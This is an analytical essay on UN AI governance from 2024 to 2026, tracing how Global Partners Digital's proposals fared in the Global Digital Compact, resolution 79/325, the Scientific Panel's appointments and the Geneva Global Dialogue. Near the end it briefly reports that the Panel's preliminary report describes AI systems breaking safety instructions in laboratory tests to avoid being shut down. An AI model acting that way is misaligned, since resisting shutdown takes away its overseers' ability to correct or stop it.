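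States instead weakened the Compact's commitment to the service. In the zero draft, they would have asked the Secretary-General for a proposal to establish it. In paragraph 24 of the adopted Compact, they only acknowledge OHCHR's efforts to provide such advice, on request and within existing and voluntary resources. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* describes this as part of a wider reduction of OHCHR's role. CIVICUS Lens' *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights* is more favourable, and describes even the mention of the service as an innovation. Still, a service that depends on donations may be able to answer a ministry's questions, but it would struggle to align AI rules across the world.

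States removed the promotion of safety standards from the Dialogue's description, as GPD had wanted. They agreed to hold the Dialogue alongside existing UN meetings, with governments and other stakeholders taking part, and left its rules for later. But GPD had proposed a strong OHCHR service as well as a Dialogue separate from norm-setting, and the agreement did not include the service.

States also replaced the proposed fund with a request that the Secretary-General develop voluntary ways to finance AI training and capacity, taking the Advisory Body's ideas into account. GPD had asked that the fund wait until the UN was monitoring risks and coordinating standards based on human rights. In July 2026 the South Centre was still calling for the fund's creation. The Panel and the Dialogue have therefore come before the fund, as GPD wanted, but without the OHCHR-led coordination that was also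 meant to precede it.

### The argument over the Advisory Body's final report

The Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024, three days before states adopted the Compact. It recommended a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for training and capacity building, a global fund, a framework for AI training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. GPD responded on 30 September in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), welcoming some of the proposals but saying it was disappointed by them overall.

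GPD had liked the interim report's principle that "form follows function", under which the UN would decide what work was needed before designing institutions. It thought the final report had abandoned this principle in favour of filling gaps in existing AI governance, and that the new bodies might attract too little support to matter in a field already crowded with initiatives.

The Advisory Body had deliberately chosen a modest structure. After its consultations, it concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Feedback also suggested that such powers would need treaty obligations first. States could reconsider if AI's risks became more serious.

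The final days before the Compact's adoption support this caution. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted UN member states*, more than ten states had broken the silence procedure. At the summit, Russia and five other states tried to add a paragraph against UN intervention in domestic matters to the Pact for the Future. GPD had also placed enforcement last in its scheme because states did not yet agree on it, so it was asking more for a clearer enforcement plan than for stronger powers.

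GPD objected more strongly to the reduced emphasis on coordinating norms, which it called an error because harmonising norms on the basis of human rights is central to the UN's mission. The Advisory Body replied in effect that human rights were a "foundational commitment" behind all seven recommendations. But that commitment still needed a body to carry it out, and none of the recommendations made OHCHR responsible for aligning AI rules. The Advisory Body listed OHCHR among the agencies that might lend staff to the AI office. It also proposed a steering committee for the UN's AI work and named the agencies for telecommunications, trade and education as joint leaders with the office, but not OHCHR.

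Global Partners Digital also repeated that risk monitoring and common standards should come before access. The Advisory Body, by contrast, hoped the fund would finance its first projects within six months of being set up.

GPD also worried that the proposed office would centralise UN work on digital policy. That work had been spread across many agencies and forums, which gave outsiders several ways to influence it, and a single office might be more closed. The Advisory Body did not name a city, but GPD expected the office to be in New York and to grow out of the existing office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. In the Compact, states had asked the Secretary-General for a similar proposal, and this move towards centralisation was GPD's only substantial criticism of the adopted Compact in its September analysis. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19, in *UN: Global Digital Compact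 must build a truly collaborative digital future*, likewise warned against new bodies that duplicated or undermined the IGF and the WSIS process.

The Advisory Body expected one small office to cost less than separate support for each initiative, and to help UN agencies share information and work with civil society. GPD had complained about fragmented AI governance, and as a small organisation it could benefit from having fewer offices to follow. The older forums keep their value if the new office only circulates information. The risk is that it also decides whom the UN consults, since a group that it leaves out will then have fewer other places to raise its concerns. The Advisory Body promised "outreach to diverse stakeholders" without giving them any formal say in the office's decisions.

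## Who should sit on the Scientific Panel and speak in the Global Dialogue?

After adopting the Global Digital Compact, states still had to decide who would choose the Scientific Panel's members, what the Panel would produce and who could speak at the Global Dialogue. GPD and ECNL sent the UN their proposals in February 2025, a month before the first draft appeared.

ECNL and Global Partners Digital suggested a Panel of 50 to 100 members. It would include people from civil society, universities, standards bodies, international organisations and states, and companies could nominate independent experts. The UN would invite applications publicly, and an independent committee with members from each of these groups would oversee the selection. Members would have to declare their interests and funding, and the UN would publish the declarations. Companies could pay into a trust fund but could not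 directly finance anyone's participation.

GPD and ECNL proposed that the UN's digital office run the secretariat, with help from a small advisory council that included OHCHR and a civil society representative. The Panel would not have to reach consensus, a lesson they had taken from the UN's climate panel. They also wanted the Panel to write guidelines for human rights impact assessments as well as review research, and to devote its annual report to those guidelines and to methods of measuring AI's risks.

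Giving interest groups seats on a scientific body is awkward, because a member who represents a group has a reason to defend its position. GPD and ECNL replied that technical experts alone would miss many of AI's effects on people. They wanted specialists in human rights, labour and the environment, as well as members from communities that AI systems affect.

For the Dialogue, they asked for more open rules than the General Assembly's, which restrict the role of people outside government. They wanted it to meet at or alongside the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). They also proposed that industry-funded groups should not count as civil society. Their examples were trade associations, think tanks that get most of their money from industry, and organisations whose aims are influenced by corporate funding. GPD may well pass this test despite its corporate funders, but outsiders could not check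 without knowing how much those funders give.

### The drafts of 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. Their first draft, summarised in CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, divided the Panel into two groups. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to direct the work, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to it. The total of 60 fell within GPD's range, but states would have elected two-thirds of the members. In a joint letter that April, ARTICLE 19 (2025) and others objected to this "government-centric approach" and asked for safeguards against both state dominance and corporate capture.

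Rev1, published on 15 May, came closest to what GPD wanted. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people would choose a 40-member Panel. States would elect half of the committee and the Secretary-General would appoint the other half, so civil society would still have no seats to fill.

Negotiators dropped the committee in June. Under Rev2 of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the Secretary-General would recommend a closed list of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. The draft only "encourages" candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. Global Partners Digital called Rev2 "a clear regression" and complained that it reduced stakeholder participation in the Dialogue to a single plenary segment.

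GPD was right about the appointments, but the rest of Rev2 was more mixed. Rev1 had described the Dialogue's thematic discussions as multistakeholder. Rev2 dropped that description but still opened the Dialogue as a whole to "all relevant stakeholders". Negotiators also removed two provisions that would have strengthened governments: a new General Assembly "Plenary on AI" that would have discussed the Panel's work twice a year, and a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt. In the same article, GPD asked for the Dialogue to avoid "purely state negotiated outcomes", and Rev2 was an improvement on that point.

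It didn't last. Rev3, on 24 June, provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Rev4, on 17 July, replaced the resolution with a declaration that states would negotiate and others could endorse. The final text provides only for "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings".

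Rev4 of the UN General Assembly text also made disclosure of conflicts of interest compulsory, a clear gain for GPD. But states made a late change in their own favour, so the adopted resolution requires the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to their nominations and doesn't mention anyone else's. Rev2 had asked him to consider nominations from both states and others, and Rev4 had mentioned neither.

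### The case for putting states first

In June 2025 the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, said it could not support the draft. According to GPD, the bloc wanted the new institutions to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws, and it insisted on the primacy of states. GPD thought this position left little room for people outside government.

The bloc had its own concern about exclusion. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Iraq spoke for the bloc and stressed sovereignty, equity and the full inclusion of developing countries in AI governance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. A meeting open to everyone favours those who can afford to attend. A small African ministry may have fewer AI specialists than a single American company or a large European campaign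 group, but the rule of one state, one vote gives it equal standing. Governments will also have to carry out whatever the UN recommends.

Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc, also argues for involving states in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, because governments may treat scientific findings from a body they have no connection to as irrelevant. The bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Global North countries opposed any channel for government influence.

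The weakness of state primacy is that a government also speaks for the people it harms. If a ministry uses AI to track journalists, its country's ambassador is unlikely to raise this at the UN. GPD's best argument for a multistakeholder process is that those journalists need another way to be heard.

Priorities also differ. The consultations before the first Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. Giving non-governmental speakers more time could therefore move the agenda away from what many developing countries want most. However, *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia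 and Africa, and that civil society sent more of them than any other group, so it would be wrong to treat civil society as a northern lobby.

The G77 and GPD also had some common ground. At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, the bloc welcomed a platform for governments, academia, companies and civil society (*Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2025). In April 2026 it asked for travel support for developing countries' representatives. GPD and ECNL had also wanted the UN to help pay for participation, because unpaid work tends to exclude the people with the least money.

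### What states adopted

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The table compares GPD's requests, most of them from the February submission, with the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| GPD's request | Resolution 79/325 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel:** 50 to 100 members | 40 members, serving three years in a personal capacity | Not met |
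| Public call for applications | "Published criteria-based open call" | Met |
| Independent nomination committee | Secretary-General recommends a list; General Assembly appoints | Not met |
| Human rights and social expertise, with seats for each stakeholder group | Expertise in AI "and related fields", an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance by region and gender; no reserved seats | Partly met |
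| Published declarations of interests | Full disclosure required, before and after appointment; no duty to publish | Partly met |
| No direct industry funding of members | Companies may support the Panel's work; contributions must be public | Not met |
| Advisory council with OHCHR | No council; support from across the UN system | Not met |
| No forced consensus | No consensus rule, but no duty to record disagreement | Partly met |
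| Guidance on human rights impact assessment | "Non-prescriptive" summaries of existing research | Not met |
| **Dialogue:** open rules on participation | "All relevant stakeholders" involved; no rules on speaking time | Partly met |
| Meetings at or beside the IGF | Held beside a UN telecommunications summit in 2026 and a UN science forum in 2027 | Not met |
| Identification of banned systems | Human rights is a listed topic; no mention of bans | Not met |
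| Links to OHCHR and the Universal Periodic Review | Neither named | Not met |
| No purely state-negotiated outcomes (June 2025) | Co-chairs write a summary; states later seek "common understandings", considering others' contributions | Partly met |

The missing link to OHCHR matters more than the Panel's size, because without that link the Panel and the Dialogue have no formal duty to use the UN's existing human rights work. Forty members can do the work of fifty, and GPD had described its own figure only as probable.

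The resolution also excludes military AI. GPD had warned in June that this could leave out systems with both military and civilian uses. For example, an army and a police force might use the same face recognition software, and the resolution does not explain how the Panel should treat it.

### How the UN chose the forty

The Secretary-General opened the call for candidates in October 2025 and announced his list on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* puts the number of candidates at more than 2,600. Citizen Portal's *UN announces independent international scientific panel on AI approved by General Assembly*, a machine-written summary of a UN briefing, reports that the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital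 office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. If that is accurate, UN agencies, not including OHCHR, did the review that GPD had wanted an independent committee to do.

The Assembly appointed all 40 Panel members on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and that the United States called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it thought the expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest. Published declarations of interests would have helped other governments judge that complaint.

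Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chairs the Panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. GPD and ECNL had asked for one co-chair from civil society or academia, and this choice arguably meets that request. The Panel's independence from industry is less certain. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. GPD's proposal would have let companies nominate independent experts, but a company's employee is hardly independent of it.

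The Panel first met in March and published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. Human rights form one of the report's seven subject areas, and two of the nine UN officials who served as rapporteurs came from OHCHR. The report describes dozens of governance tools meant to build ethics and human rights into AI systems, but finds that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. That criticism may well apply to the impact assessments GPD favours. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Panel plans a separate brief on how well governance tools work, though its co-chairs have declined to make policy recommendations.

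The Panel's preliminary report presents a "broad consensus" that does not commit every member to every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that this obscures disagreements a scientific body should show. Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel. They also noted that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of members' interests. They found no evidence that anyone had captured the Panel, but thought readers needed these details to judge its independence.

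Tucker and colleagues also questioned why catastrophic risks received more attention than the everyday harms of existing systems. The Panel may have good reason for this emphasis, because its report describes AI systems that broke safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. But the Panel did not explain how it ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether members based the order on the evidence or on their own interests.

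### Should the Dialogue set norms?

In 2024 GPD wanted OHCHR to coordinate norms and the Dialogue only to bring people together. Less than a year later, GPD and ECNL asked the Dialogue to identify AI systems that states should prohibit and to begin a consultation to produce guidelines for obtaining and deploying AI. The most likely reason is that the Compact had left OHCHR with only a voluntary advisory service, so the Dialogue was the best forum still available.

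The request on bans can be reconciled with GPD's earlier view. GPD believes that existing human rights law rules out some systems, so no one would need to write a new norm. OHCHR and the UN's independent experts would interpret the law, and the Dialogue would present their conclusions to governments. At one session, for example, participants could ask which countries have acted on OHCHR's call for a moratorium on high-risk AI and what is stopping the others.

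The guidelines are harder to reconcile with GPD's 2024 division of labour. Human rights law gives a health ministry principles for buying diagnostic software but no procedure, so someone has to write one, and doing so is norm-setting even if the procedure is voluntary. In May 2026, the Global Digital Rights Coalition went further and wanted the Dialogue to help set standards for putting OHCHR's moratoria into practice, by which time the 2024 division had largely disappeared.

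Even a list of bans needs someone to approve it. Any government can disown a list that the co-chairs write themselves. States may weaken the list if they negotiate it, and GPD has opposed outcomes that states negotiate alone. States and other participants could draft it together, but resolution 79/325 provides no procedure for this.

### Speaking time in Geneva

The Coalition had worked on the review of the World Summit on the Information Society before turning to the UN's AI bodies in early 2026. On 16 April, GPD headed the 32 signatories of a letter to the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the letter. The signatories wanted non-governmental participants to have at least half of the speaking time, in sessions where they and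 governments could answer each other directly. They also asked for a civil society liaison to support the co-chairs before, during and after the meeting and possibly help with the summary. The Coalition repeated both requests in its submission on 7 May.

The signatories called their proposals "not novel demands" because UN texts already promise meaningful participation. But the texts they quoted do not promise half the time, which would be hard to spare in a two-day meeting. If each of the 163 national delegations in Geneva had spoken for three minutes, governments alone would have needed just over eight hours. The letter's better idea was to build sessions around narrow topics chosen in advance, which would leave less room for prepared national statements.

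More than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue on 6–7 July, including over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations outside national governments, according to CADE. On the first morning, the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments two hours of high-level discussion and other stakeholders one. Two of the four thematic discussions ran at the same time that afternoon, so an organisation that could send only one person had to choose between them. Participants had to sign up beforehand to speak in the thematic sessions, which made the direct exchange that the Coalition wanted difficult.

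The organisers invited stakeholders outside government, as well as states, to help lead the thematic discussions, and almost 200 people and organisations responded, according to a letter from the United Nations (2026). One of the four themes was human rights, which partly met the Coalition's request for a standing agenda item on rights and gender equality.

In late July, the Coalition and four other civil society coalitions published their assessment through the Global Network Initiative. They praised the co-chairs but found that too few women and Indigenous Peoples had a voice at the meeting, discussion of human rights was uneven, and direct exchange between governments and others was limited. Their procedural requests were more modest than half the speaking time. They asked for help with visas, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way to contribute for people who could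 not attend or get a chance to speak.

The co-chairs' four areas of "emerging convergence" include none of the prohibited uses that the coalitions had listed, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs wrote that human rights, and especially the protection of children from AI-related harms, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". A government can accept that wording without giving up any AI system. The coalitions' entries on lethal force and targeting also fell largely outside the Dialogue's mandate, which covers only civilian AI.

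Aneja and Gupta doubted that better procedures would be enough. They credited the Dialogue with bringing concerns about corporate power and human rights into a high-level forum, but pointed out that it cannot turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They wanted formal ways for evidence from civil society to shape its priorities and findings. The limited American presence also reduced the Dialogue's reach. A White House adviser spoke, but the United States took part only at working level.

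The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3–4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The five coalitions want the new co-chairs to consult people at the IGF in December 2026, roughly halfway between the first and second Dialogues. The co-chairs must also lead the talks on "common understandings". Other stakeholders may contribute to these talks, but only governments will decide what has been agreed.
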